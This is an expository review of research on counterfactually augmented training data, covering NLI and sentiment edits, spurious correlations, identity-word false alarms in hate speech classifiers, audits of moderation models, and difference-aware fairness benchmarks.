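In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) proposed a reason why training on edited examples helps. In their simplest model, one feature of a text determines the label, and a second feature only tends to occur with the first. A program that measured the first feature perfectly would ignore the second. But if it measures the first imperfectly, as they argue real language models do, it also gives some weight to the second, which provides extra information about the label. Editing the first feature while leaving the second alone breaks the connection between them, so the second becomes useless for prediction.

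They tested this by replacing parts of film reviews with random words. When they replaced the words that people had marked as reasons for the verdict, a simple classifier's accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. When they replaced all the other words, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 points on Yelp. The unmarked words apparently helped only with film reviews. This is good evidence that people can identify words that matter in new settings, but it doesn't show that an editor who changes one such word has changed all of them.

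Other researchers compared edited data with equal amounts of ordinary data and found that editing gave little or no advantage. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) had workers edit yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, mostly so that the answer changed. They estimated that an edit cost 20 cents and a new question about 60 cents, so the budget for 1,500 new questions would instead pay for 750 new questions with three edits each, 3,000 in total. Models trained on the larger dataset were more accurate. But when the researchers assumed equal costs, and so compared datasets of equal size, edits made no difference on two of three test sets. Joshi and He cite another study in which edits and new examples did cost about the same.

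In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, separately on three datasets: 1,700 original inference pairs, those pairs plus the edited versions published by Kaushik and his co-authors (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary pairs from SNLI. They tested it on MNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from ten more varied sources. Adding edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding the same number of ordinary pairs helped just as much.

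### How a useful feature comes to look useless

Joshi and He offer an explanation for these mixed results. In their example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the hypothesis contradict the premise.

A model that counts words and sees only this pair will learn that the verb decides the answer. Every other word, including "two", appears once with each label and so gets no weight. The model will fail on a hypothesis about "three children", which contradicts the premise because of the number. It learns to ignore "two" in the same way that a model learns to ignore "horror". Editors left "horror" alone because it is irrelevant and "two" because they had already changed the verb, but the training data doesn't show this difference.

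Joshi and He make the argument precise with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature averages μ when y is 1 and −μ when y is −1, with random variation around those averages that has a standard deviation of 1. Only the robust features are certain to keep this relation in new settings. With unlimited data, the weights that best predict the label are

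$$\hat{w} = \mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

Let μ_r and μ_s be the lists of averages for the robust and spurious features, and suppose each list has a squared length of 1, so the two kinds of feature are equally informative in the original data. The resulting weights are μ_r/3 on the robust features and μ_s/3 on the spurious ones, so the model relies equally on both. An ideal model would use μ_r/2 on the robust features and 0 on the spurious ones.

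An edit reverses the label and moves the chosen features from the average for the old label to the average for the new one. If editors move every robust feature this way and leave the spurious ones unchanged, the spurious features have the same average for both labels across the combined data. Their weight then falls to zero, and the robust features receive exactly their ideal weights, without anyone having to identify the spurious features.

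If editors change only some of the robust features, the unedited ones also have the same average for both labels, so their weight falls to zero. Let a be the sum of the squared averages of the edited features. It ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the robust information the edits cover. Suppose editors change the verb, for which μ is 0.5, but never the number, for which μ is 0.87, and there is also a spurious feature for which μ is 1. Then a is 0.5², or 0.25.

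| Training data | Weight on verb | Weight on number | Weight on spurious feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Both robust features edited | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the verb edited | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The error is the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on test data where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. Editing only the verb removes the spurious feature but also the number, which is the more informative of the two robust features. The model's error here would have been lower without any edits.

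### Checking the threshold

Proposition 1 in Joshi and He's paper states when incomplete edits do more harm than good. Without edits, the error is 1/6. According to the proposition, incomplete edits produce a larger error whenever

$$a < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

The proof in their appendix contains a mistake that makes this threshold too high. It treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data. But both depend on the label, so they tend to rise and fall together. Their correlation increases one of the terms that the proof subtracts from a to 2a/(1 + a). The error with incomplete edits is then

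$$\ell = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{1+a} - \frac{2a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

This is larger than 1/6 only if a is below 0.5. Under both the published threshold of 0.767 and the corrected threshold of 0.5, the edits hurt in the table's example, where a is 0.25 and the error rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The two thresholds give different results when a is between 0.5 and 0.767. At 0.6, for instance, the published proposition implies that the edits hurt, but the corrected error is 0.125, so they help.

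The break-even point is the same when measured by accuracy. If each model predicts the label from the sign of its output, the ideal model is right on 84 percent of the test data and the model trained without edits on 76 percent. The model trained only on verb edits is right on 69 percent when a is 0.25, and matches the model trained without edits when a is 0.5.

The threshold also depends on how strong the spurious correlation is. If the squared length of μ_s is 0.25 instead of 1, removing the spurious features helps less, and the edits have to cover 80 percent of the robust information to improve accuracy. In this model, incomplete edits help most when the spurious correlation in the original data is strong.

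Nobody can calculate *a* for real text, because the text's robust features aren't a list of independent numbers. The theoretical model shows how edits could hide useful features, but measuring how often this happens requires experiments.

### Accuracy on other kinds of edit

To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted the published inference edits into six types: replacing a single word, replacing a phrase, inserting words, deleting words, changing a number or quantity, and changing a negation. For each of the three most common types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 unedited pairs. They then measured its accuracy on each type of edit.

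| Training data | Word replaced | Phrase replaced | Words inserted | Words deleted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 76.8% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 61.8% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 75.3% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 70.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

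Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points but lowered it on word replacements by about 7. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on word replacements but lowered it on every other type of edit. Training on phrase replacements did less damage, probably because they include many different kinds of changes.

Some of these differences may be due to which examples the researchers drew. In an appendix, they report repeating the experiment with five samples. Training on insertions still lowered accuracy on replaced words, though only from 75.1 to 71.1 percent. It also lowered accuracy on changed negations from 66.8 to 57.8 percent, but that test had only 80 examples. Models trained on word replacements now did better than models trained on unedited examples on every type of edit. The evidence that training on insertions keeps models from learning other robust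 features is therefore fairly good, but the evidence about word replacements is weak.

The proportion of edits also matters. In another experiment, Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, only a tenth of them edits, and most of the losses disappeared. A model trained with insertions was correct on 80.4 percent of the edits that replaced words, compared with 79.9 percent for a model trained without edits. The unedited examples presumably still contained enough evidence that verbs and numbers matter.

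The results for yes-or-no questions were also more encouraging. Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 ordinary training questions with edited ones. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all four other types of edit, including a rise from 69.0 to 80.8 percent on replaced phrases. Training on changed negations lowered accuracy on replaced phrases from 69.0 to 66.7 percent and on replaced words from 65.8 to 63.2 percent.

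Greater variety should help if the problem is that editors change too few kinds of feature. Joshi and He kept the number of inference examples at 1,400 and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as variety increased.

Collecting more edits did not have the same effect. With fewer than about 2,000 training examples, models did better on MNLI if the data included edits. With more examples, this advantage faded, and models trained on unedited data did better. For yes-or-no questions, adding more edited data made models worse on questions from another dataset. An edited example repeats most of its original, so it adds fewer new subjects and phrasings than a new example would. Huang and colleagues counted 60,200 distinct four-word sequences in the ordinary inference pairs, but only 42,500 in an equal number of pairs that included edits.

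Automatically generated edits show a similar pattern. *CREST* (2023) describes a program that generates edited film reviews. Adding enough of these reviews to equal 4 percent of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every other dataset tested, but accuracy on those datasets started to fall when the proportion reached 85 percent.

The way a program chooses its edits can also limit their variety. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, identified words likely to determine whether a review is positive or negative and replaced them with antonyms. In "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", their program would change "boring" to "interesting" and leave "free", which a classifier had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of a bad review. Training on these edits made classifiers 12 to 25 points more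 accurate on reviews edited by people. But a program that only substitutes antonyms will never make a review sarcastic or turn praise for a film into a statement of what the writer had hoped for.

One remedy is to relax the rule that an edit should be as small as possible. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, reversing their verdicts. In some settings, these rewrites were better training data than human edits.

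### Spurious correlations that editing strengthens

Joshi and He's linear model assumes that editors leave spurious features alone, but editors may add words that are already misleading. In SNLI, a hypothesis that contains "no", "not" or "n't" is more often a contradiction than anything else. Joshi and He found that contradictions made up an even larger share of these hypotheses once the data included edited examples.

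One experiment used examples from a published stress test that adds the words "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which is awkward but doesn't change the right answer. Models trained on unedited pairs were right 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.6 percent for models trained on the same number of pairs with edits. The gap also appeared on ordinary MNLI hypotheses that contain a negation but are not contradictions, where accuracy was 63.3 percent for models trained without edits and 55.7 percent for models trained with them.

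Huang and colleagues had already observed the drop on the stress test, and suspected that the edits had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction. In their experiment, the model trained on the 1,700 original pairs plus the edits did worse than the one trained on the originals alone, so the edits had taught it something harmful.

Joshi and He found that editing also strengthened the association between shared words and entailment, because entailments made up a larger share of the pairs with high word overlap after editing. A model may learn from this association to conclude that a hypothesis follows when nearly all its words appear in the premise, which is wrong for pairs such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". Joshi and He could not show that the edits made models worse in this respect, because models trained with and without them both scored below 10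 percent on a test designed to expose this mistake.

These patterns arise because workers want to finish quickly. The people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses saw a photo caption and had to invent a hypothesis for each label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) describes their shortcuts. A worker can contradict a caption about a boy in a pool by writing "Nobody is in a pool". The words "nobody is" appear 1,784 times in the training data, always in a contradiction. A worker can write something that must be true by making the caption vaguer, so that a dog running in a field becomes an animal outside. For something that might be true, a worker can guess at a purpose, for instance that a man doing tricks on a dirt bike is practicing for a competition.

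An editor who has to change a label with as few words as possible has even more reason to use these shortcuts. Inserting "not" turns many true statements into contradictions. One edit in Kaushik and his co-authors' data removes a negation instead, changing "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses" to make the hypothesis true. Another turns a neutral hypothesis into an entailment by deleting "while camping", a detail the premise doesn't mention. Such deletions are an easy way to make a hypothesis true, and they also increase the proportion of its words that appear in the premise. Each edit is correct, but many edits of the same kind teach the model a false rule. A dataset about hate speech could teach a similar false rule about words for minorities.

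### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, examined mathematically when editing removes correlations between single words and labels. They argue that no word should predict the label by itself in any task that requires understanding language, because the label depends on how words combine. Even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic review. They conclude that an editor should aim to change the label about half the time, whichever word the edit affects.

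If editors turn 100 entailments into contradictions by adding "not" to each hypothesis, the word always appears with the contradiction label in the resulting data. If they also add "not" to 100 other hypotheses in ways that leave the label as entailment, the word appears equally often with both labels, and a model has to use the rest of the sentence to predict the label.

The calculation is different for words that editors leave alone. Suppose that 80 percent of the reviews containing "romantic" are favorable, and an edit that keeps the word changes the verdict with probability s. The share of favorable reviews among the edited ones is

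$$0.8(1-s) + 0.2s$$

The share is 0.5 when half the edits change the label (s = 0.5), as Gardner and his co-authors recommend, and 0.2 when every edit does. But their analysis covers only the edited texts. Kaushik and his co-authors trained on originals and edits together, where the shares of 0.8 and 0.2 average to 0.5. Changing the label with every edit therefore works well for words that editors leave unchanged, as long as the originals stay in the data. It works badly for words such as "not" that editors add to change the label.

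Gardner and his co-authors compared their prediction with published edits. For yes-or-no questions, 43 percent of the edits in which a typical word appeared changed the answer, and most of the correlations between single words and answers were no longer detectable in the edited questions. For film reviews, every edit changed the verdict, and the edited reviews had about as many such correlations as the originals. The prediction depends on the choice of word and the change of label being independent, which the researchers admit is unrealistic for human editors. They suggest using the prediction as a guideline and checking for new correlations as the edits come in.

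### Balanced words and biased models

A model may still be biased even if every word in its training data is balanced across the labels. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith tried to balance thousands of words at once without writing new text. They weighted the training examples so that each word would appear about equally with every label. If "nobody" almost always occurs in contradictions, the few other examples that contain it count for more during training.

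The researchers reduced the average imbalance in three of four datasets. They then trained three copies of RoBERTa-large on each of those three datasets and tested them on sentences containing the words that were originally most unbalanced. If a model still relies on such words, it should be more accurate when a word appears with its usual label than when it appears with another.

After reweighting, the models were still significantly more accurate on the usual labels for two of the datasets, SNLI and a collection of possibly duplicate questions, with p-values of about 0.00001 or lower. The evidence was weaker than before reweighting, but p-values don't measure how large the remaining difference was. The third dataset showed no significant difference after reweighting, and the evidence for one had already been weak.

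RoBERTa might have acquired these associations from its pretraining data. To check, Serrano and her co-authors trained smaller models from scratch on only the reweighted data. These models were also biased on all three datasets.

One possible reason is that combinations of words can still predict the label when single words don't. The following four hypotheses are an invented example.

| Hypothesis | Label |
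|---|---|
| A man is sleeping | Contradiction |
| A man is eating | Entailment |
| A woman is sleeping | Entailment |
| A woman is eating | Contradiction |

Each of the words "man", "woman", "sleeping" and "eating" appears once with each label, so each word is balanced. But anyone who knows both the person and the activity can predict the label without seeing the premise. When Serrano and her co-authors checked 200 pairs of adjacent words in each dataset, they found that balancing single words had made the pairs less balanced. In SNLI, the average imbalance for pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

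A lack of variety may also be a reason. Giving more weight to 13 unusual sentences with "nobody" doesn't add new uses of the word, and the training data still contains more than 2,000 different contradictions. The unusual examples may also be mislabeled or harder to judge. If so, models would be less accurate on them even without relying on the word, and the test would overstate the bias.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing data may not be enough to remove such biases from models. Label-flipping edits have one advantage over reweighting, because they add new sentences that pair familiar words with unfamiliar labels. But edits that balance single words could also leave pairs of words correlated with labels.

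### Newer editors and newer models

BERT and RoBERTa are tiny compared with today's chat models, and a model trained on far more text may already have learned that both verbs and numbers matter. Joshi and He found a hint of this on MNLI, where training with edits left BERT's accuracy about the same (60.2 percent, compared with 59.7 percent without them) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0 percent. They suggest that RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than BERT, could already learn from ordinary examples what the edits were supposed to teach. A stronger model might therefore gain less from edits while still learning their false patterns.

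Recent studies have mostly changed who writes the edits. Román Jaimes had GPT-5-mini write them for SNLI, targeting the pairs of words that best predicted each label. The model edited only the premise. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" became false when the model added that the trampoline they were jumping on was inside. Keeping the hypothesis fixed guarantees that each misleading phrase in it appears equally often with two different labels. It also prevents the editor from inserting "not" into the hypothesis, which is how earlier editors had strengthened the association between that word and contradiction. Román Jaimes kept only the edits that passed every check by GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

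Román Jaimes mixed the edited pairs and their originals with an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI pairs, drawn anew for each pass through the data, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from ordinary data. After this training, the model got both the original and the edited version right in 81.0 percent of test pairs, up from 63.5 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell by only a point, to 88.4 percent.

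That is a large improvement, but the test edits came from the same process as the training edits. The instructions limited GPT-5-mini to changing the subject, the action or the setting. A model trained on these edits might still do badly when the number of children changes, and Román Jaimes's main test would not detect this. The trained model, ELECTRA-Small, was also no larger than those in the earlier studies.

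Human edits have also helped some newer models. In *COBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) added the edits of Kaushik and his co-authors to the training data of four models, including ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. Accuracy on SNLI rose by 1.8 to 4.5 points compared with no added data. The comparison does not show whether ordinary examples would have helped as much, the question Huang and colleagues had asked. The researchers also developed a method in which a language model breaks a text into short statements, changes the ones that decide the label, shuffles or deletes some of the others, and writes a new text. This method produced more varied examples, but on SNLI it beat human edits by only 2.1 points for BERT and had no advantage for ModernBERT.

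*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) reports that large language models still often fail on unfamiliar kinds of examples because of spurious correlations they learned in pretraining. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that, in training data for reward models, rewriting an answer to improve one relevant quality can inadvertently change irrelevant ones. Its method therefore adds pairs of answers that deserve equal scores, so that the model also learns which differences to ignore.

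The closest evidence on whether varied training examples help larger models comes from models that interpret images as well as text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that training such models on examples of many different spurious correlations made them less likely to rely on ones they had not seen. The training also made them worse at ordinary examples. Mixing in ordinary examples recovered much of the loss, as it had in Joshi and He's experiment with 7,000 inference examples.

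None of these newer studies repeats Joshi and He's main experiment on a large chat model. Researchers could do so by training one on edits that change only verbs, then testing it on edits that change only numbers. Comparing it with a model trained on the same amount of unedited data would show whether training on verb edits can cause a model that already handles numbers correctly to ignore them.

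## Classifiers that mistake identity words for hate speech

Training on edited examples can make a model overlook useful features that editors left alone and rely too heavily on the words they changed. In hate speech data, editors often make a post harmless by replacing the name of a group. A classifier trained on such edits may treat the name itself as hateful and flag harmless posts by or about members of the group.

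### How an edit ties a word to a label

*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen et al., 2021) gives an example from a hate speech dataset in which an editor made a post harmless by replacing "immigrants" with "my brother". The third post below is invented.

| Post | Right label |
|---|---|
| "Lets talk about the antithesis of hard work: immigrants" | Hateful |
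| "Lets talk about the antithesis of hard work: my brother" | Not hateful |
| "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street" | Not hateful |

Suppose a word-counting classifier trains on the first two posts. "Immigrants" appears only in the hateful one, so the classifier will flag the bakery post. The first post is hateful because it combines a group with an insult, but the edit removed only the group. If the editor had changed "antithesis" to "definition" instead, the data would have included a harmless post about immigrants.

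Identity words are often strongly associated with hate speech in unedited data. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that in HateXplain, a widely used dataset, 85 percent of sentences with neutral terms for minorities were labeled "hate speech".

Edited posts can strengthen the association between identity words and hate speech if they replace ordinary harmless posts. Suppose a dataset has 400 sexist posts that all mention women and 400 harmless posts, 100 of which mention women. A post that mentions women is then sexist 80 percent of the time. If edited posts that don't mention women replace 200 of the harmless posts, including 50 of the 100 that mention women, the figure rises to 89 percent.

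### More false alarms and a better overall score

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), Sen, Samory and colleagues tested whether training on edited posts increases false alarms. Their sexism data came from *Call me sexist, but* (2020). Crowd workers for that paper learned to recognize sexism from a codebook based on psychological scales, then made small edits to turn sexist posts into non-sexist ones. Nobody edited posts in the other direction. For hate speech, the researchers used a dataset in which experts had edited posts in both directions.

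In their 2021 paper, Sen and colleagues found that 79 percent of the sexism edits changed a gender word, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" became a remark about AI. By contrast, only 23 percent of the hate speech edits changed an identity word, while 55 percent changed emotional wording. These figures are approximate because a program used word lists to identify the types of edit.

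For the 2022 study, the researchers trained versions of BERT and a simple word-based classifier on either original posts alone or a mixture of original and edited posts. Edited posts made up about half of the mixture for hate speech and a quarter for sexism.

They tested the classifiers on tweets from other datasets that contained gender or identity words, using 2,224 tweets for sexism and 1,490 for hate speech. They also used HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases that includes many harmless uses of identity words. For sexism, they used only its 509 cases about women. The table shows BERT's results when trained without and with edited posts. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that BERT flagged, and the overall score is macro F1, which weights performance on harmful and harmless posts equally.

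| Test | False positive rate | Share of harmful posts missed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 0.16 to 0.37 | 0.64 to 0.33 | 0.57 to 0.65 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.57 to 0.41 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.36 to 0.43 | 0.44 to 0.24 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.24 to 0.08 | 0.35 to 0.13 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

On the sexism tweets, the false positive rate more than doubled, but the overall score improved because BERT missed far fewer sexist posts, so the problem was not visible from the overall score alone.

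Part of the increase may have occurred because the model became more likely to flag posts of any kind. A classifier flags a post when its score passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. The researchers did not compare the two models at the same miss rate. All the tweets contained gender or identity words, so the results don't show whether the model also became more likely to flag posts without them.

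The exception was hate speech on HateCheck, where BERT's false positive rate fell from 0.24 to 0.08. To find out why, the researchers read cases that BERT misjudged only when trained without edits. These included praise for minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". The researchers suggest that the many edits to emotional wording taught BERT to recognize such statements. An edit that changes "hate" to "adore" but keeps "Muslims" shows the model the same group in a hateful post and a harmless one.

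That explanation is plausible, but only BERT improved, and only on HateCheck. BERT's false positive rate for hate speech rose on real tweets, and the word-based classifier's rose on both tests. HateCheck's short, explicit sentences may be unusually easy for a model that has learned to focus on emotional words.

### Mixing different kinds of edit

The researchers then compared models trained on different kinds of edits, with edited posts making up 20 percent of the training data each time. For some models, all the edits were to the words most closely tied to the concept, meaning gender words for sexism and identity words for hate speech. For others, all the edits were general ones, such as adding "not" or, for hate speech, changing emotional wording. For the rest, the edits were an equal mixture of both kinds.

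On HateCheck, the models trained only on edits to gender or identity words had the highest false positive rates for both tasks. For hate speech, training on the mixture reduced false positives without lowering the overall score. The choice was harder for sexism, because training only on edits to gender words also gave a high overall score. On tweets, training on edits to identity words produced the most false positives for hate speech, but no kind of edit was clearly worst for sexism.

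The effect of the edits also depended on the type of classifier. On posts with gender words from the original sexism dataset, the word-based classifier wrongly flagged 35 percent of harmless posts after training on gender-word edits, 23 percent after general edits and 25 percent after the mixture. For BERT, the figures were 29, 27 and 25 percent. The kind of edit may have made less difference to BERT because it takes account of the words around a gender word.

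### Who bears the cost

False alarms often harm the people moderation is supposed to protect. Sen and colleagues point out that people use identity words to talk about themselves and to report abuse, and that platforms often delete activists' posts by mistake. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongly removing posts about disability led people to censor themselves and use platforms less.

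Missed abuse harms the same groups, so a higher false positive rate could be worthwhile if the classifier catches enough more abuse. Whether it does depends on how common abuse is. More than half of the tweets in the sexism test were sexist, which is unlikely to be true of ordinary posts that mention women.

If 500 of 10,000 such posts were sexist and BERT had the same rates as on the tweets, training it on edited posts would raise the number of sexist posts it catches from 180 to 335. It would also raise the number of harmless posts it flags from 1,520 to 3,515, which is about 13 more false alarms for each additional sexist post caught.

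### Editors who guess the context

An editor also has to decide what a text means before changing it. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies what happens when the editor always assumes the most likely context. The paper calls such an editor a context-guessing machine, whether a person, a language model or another program.

Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. In their causal diagram, what the reviewer has to say about the product and whether the reviewer likes it both affect the text. Only the first directly affects the label, so a review's helpfulness does not depend on whether the reviewer likes the product. The type of reviewer, straightforward or sarcastic, also affects the text.

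| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

To teach the classifier to ignore the reviewer's opinion, an editor rewrites each review as if the reviewer held the opposite opinion and keeps the label. If 90 percent of reviewers are sincere and half of all reviewers like the product, 90 percent of positive reviews come from people who like it. The editor therefore treats every positive review as sincere and writes a negative version. But the other positive reviews are sarcastic, and their writers would have written neutral reviews if they had liked the product. Because the editor never writes those neutral versions, the classifier may still judge neutral reviews differently.

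This example works only if the data contains no neutral reviews. If it contained any, the editor would correctly conclude that sarcastic fans wrote them, since nobody else uses that tone, and would write positive versions with the same labels. The classifier would then learn to treat all three tones alike.

The proof in the paper uses a numerical example that avoids this problem. The text is a single number X:

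$$X = Z + 2U$$

The irrelevant detail, Z, is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The background factor, U, is −1 or 1 with probability 0.4 each and 0 with probability 0.2. The editor sees only X, guesses Z and reverses it.

| Original X | More likely Z | X after the edit | X if the editor had assumed the other Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Impossible |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 | Impossible |

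The editor always pairs 3 with 1 and −3 with −1. A classifier can give the same answer within each pair but different answers to 1 and −1, even though some texts with those values differ only in Z. Considering both possible values of Z would connect all four numbers and force the classifier to give them all the same answer.

According to the theorem, edits based on the most likely context do not, in general, guarantee counterfactual invariance. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a classifier trained on such edits will go wrong. Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors a context to assume, either by sampling contexts according to their probability or by covering all the likely ones.

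The theorem applies to edits that keep the label, so it does not strictly cover the label-flipping edits that Sen and her co-authors studied. But guessing the context can cause a similar problem there. Many groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them, and an editor who misreads a friendly use as an attack might delete the slur to make the post "harmless". The training data would then contain the slur only in posts labeled hateful.

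### Edits written by language models

Like a context-guessing machine, a language model asked for one rewrite will probably choose a common reading of the text. Random sampling may sometimes produce a different reading, but ten rewrites that share an assumption would not solve the problem. A tester could ask the model to list several plausible authors or situations and write a version for each. Mouli and colleagues did not test this on language models, so it is unclear how well it would work.

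Language models can also repeat human editors' habits. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits by two smaller models and ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. ChatGPT changed far more of each text than people did, but, like people, it often deleted gender words to make a post non-sexist. Its edits were almost as useful as human ones for training classifiers that work on new datasets.

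The researchers checked 100 edits by each model for each task. ChatGPT's edits failed to reverse the correct label in 14 percent of cases for sexism and 42 percent for hate speech. One of the smaller models changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype. In the training data, every edited post still had the opposite label from the original. If a model tries to make a harmless post hateful and only adds the name of a group, this labeling teaches the classifier that a harmless mention is hateful.

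Sen and colleagues warn that adding identity words to create hateful posts could increase false alarms, but they did not measure this. Newer models should follow the instructions more reliably, and another model could check the results, though that check can also introduce errors. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini labeled texts that people had already judged. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, and it was least accurate on texts about Asian, Black and non-binary people.

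### Current moderation models

Recent audits test finished moderation systems instead of training new ones on edited posts, so they can show whether the same errors occur but not whether edited posts caused them.

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services in 2024 and found that identity words contributed to many false alarms. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, only half of which were toxic. When the researchers replaced words for minorities with words for majority groups, all five services gave higher hate scores to the versions about LGBTQ people. However, words for Latino people often received lower scores than words for White people.

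A high false positive rate on posts about minorities does not by itself show that identity words are responsible. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B flagged 94 percent of harmless statements about groups, and also flagged a sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents. But it flagged at least 66 percent of harmless items on every other benchmark. On one of those benchmarks, swapping the letters of the two answer options reduced its false positive rate from 97 to 33 percent. OLMo 2 7B flagged 1 percent of the harmless statements about groups, but missed 72 percent of the toxic ones.

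Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, controlled for wording by naming each of seven groups in the same 421 HateCheck sentences. They tested four recent models, all of which were more than 95 percent accurate on HateCheck with hateful and harmless cases weighted equally. Differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared when the wording was the same. Most of the apparent differences had come from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

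Two of the models had nearly the opposite problem to the sexism classifiers. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Their explanations often described a statement about women as personal dislike or an attack on an individual, even though they classified the same wording about other groups as an attack on a group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

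These results on false alarms are encouraging, but HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen it in training. Comparing the seven groups with one another would also miss a tendency to wrongly flag mentions of all seven equally often, although the models' high accuracy makes a large effect unlikely.

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for classifiers. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author belonged to that community too. WildGuard, a moderation model built mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. For a slur against Black people, nearly every model's labels matched the community members' judgments less often than chance would predict.

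Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions brought some models closer to the community's judgments but made two others worse. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, the researchers instead added a rule that reclaimed language is not a violation. This raised its score for recognizing reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. But the rule also made ShieldGemma less likely to flag hateful uses. It lowered the estimated probability of a violation by 0.06 for those, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed uses.

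## Teaching a model when to ignore an attribute

A classifier that flags harmless posts because they mention women relies too heavily on words that name a group. Training it to ignore those words everywhere could correct this but would cause other mistakes, because group membership is sometimes relevant. A US store that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The US military draft has applied to men but not to women. In medicine, a patient's sex can affect which diagnoses are likely.

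In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognize such cases "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 published tests of bias in language models and found that 32 of them reward a model for treating groups identically.

### Questions on which groups differ

Wang and her co-authors wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for a distinction between two groups and half call for equal treatment. Four sets cover facts and law, such as whether a synagogue may consider only Reform Jews as executive director. The other four involve values, such as which of two assumptions about people is more harmful, or whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black workers into an occupation.

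Each model gets two scores for each set. Let A be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 that call for a distinction, on which the model picks the right group. Let W be the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks either group. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

Guessing scores about one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always picked the right group when there was one, but also picked a group on every other question, would score perfectly on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

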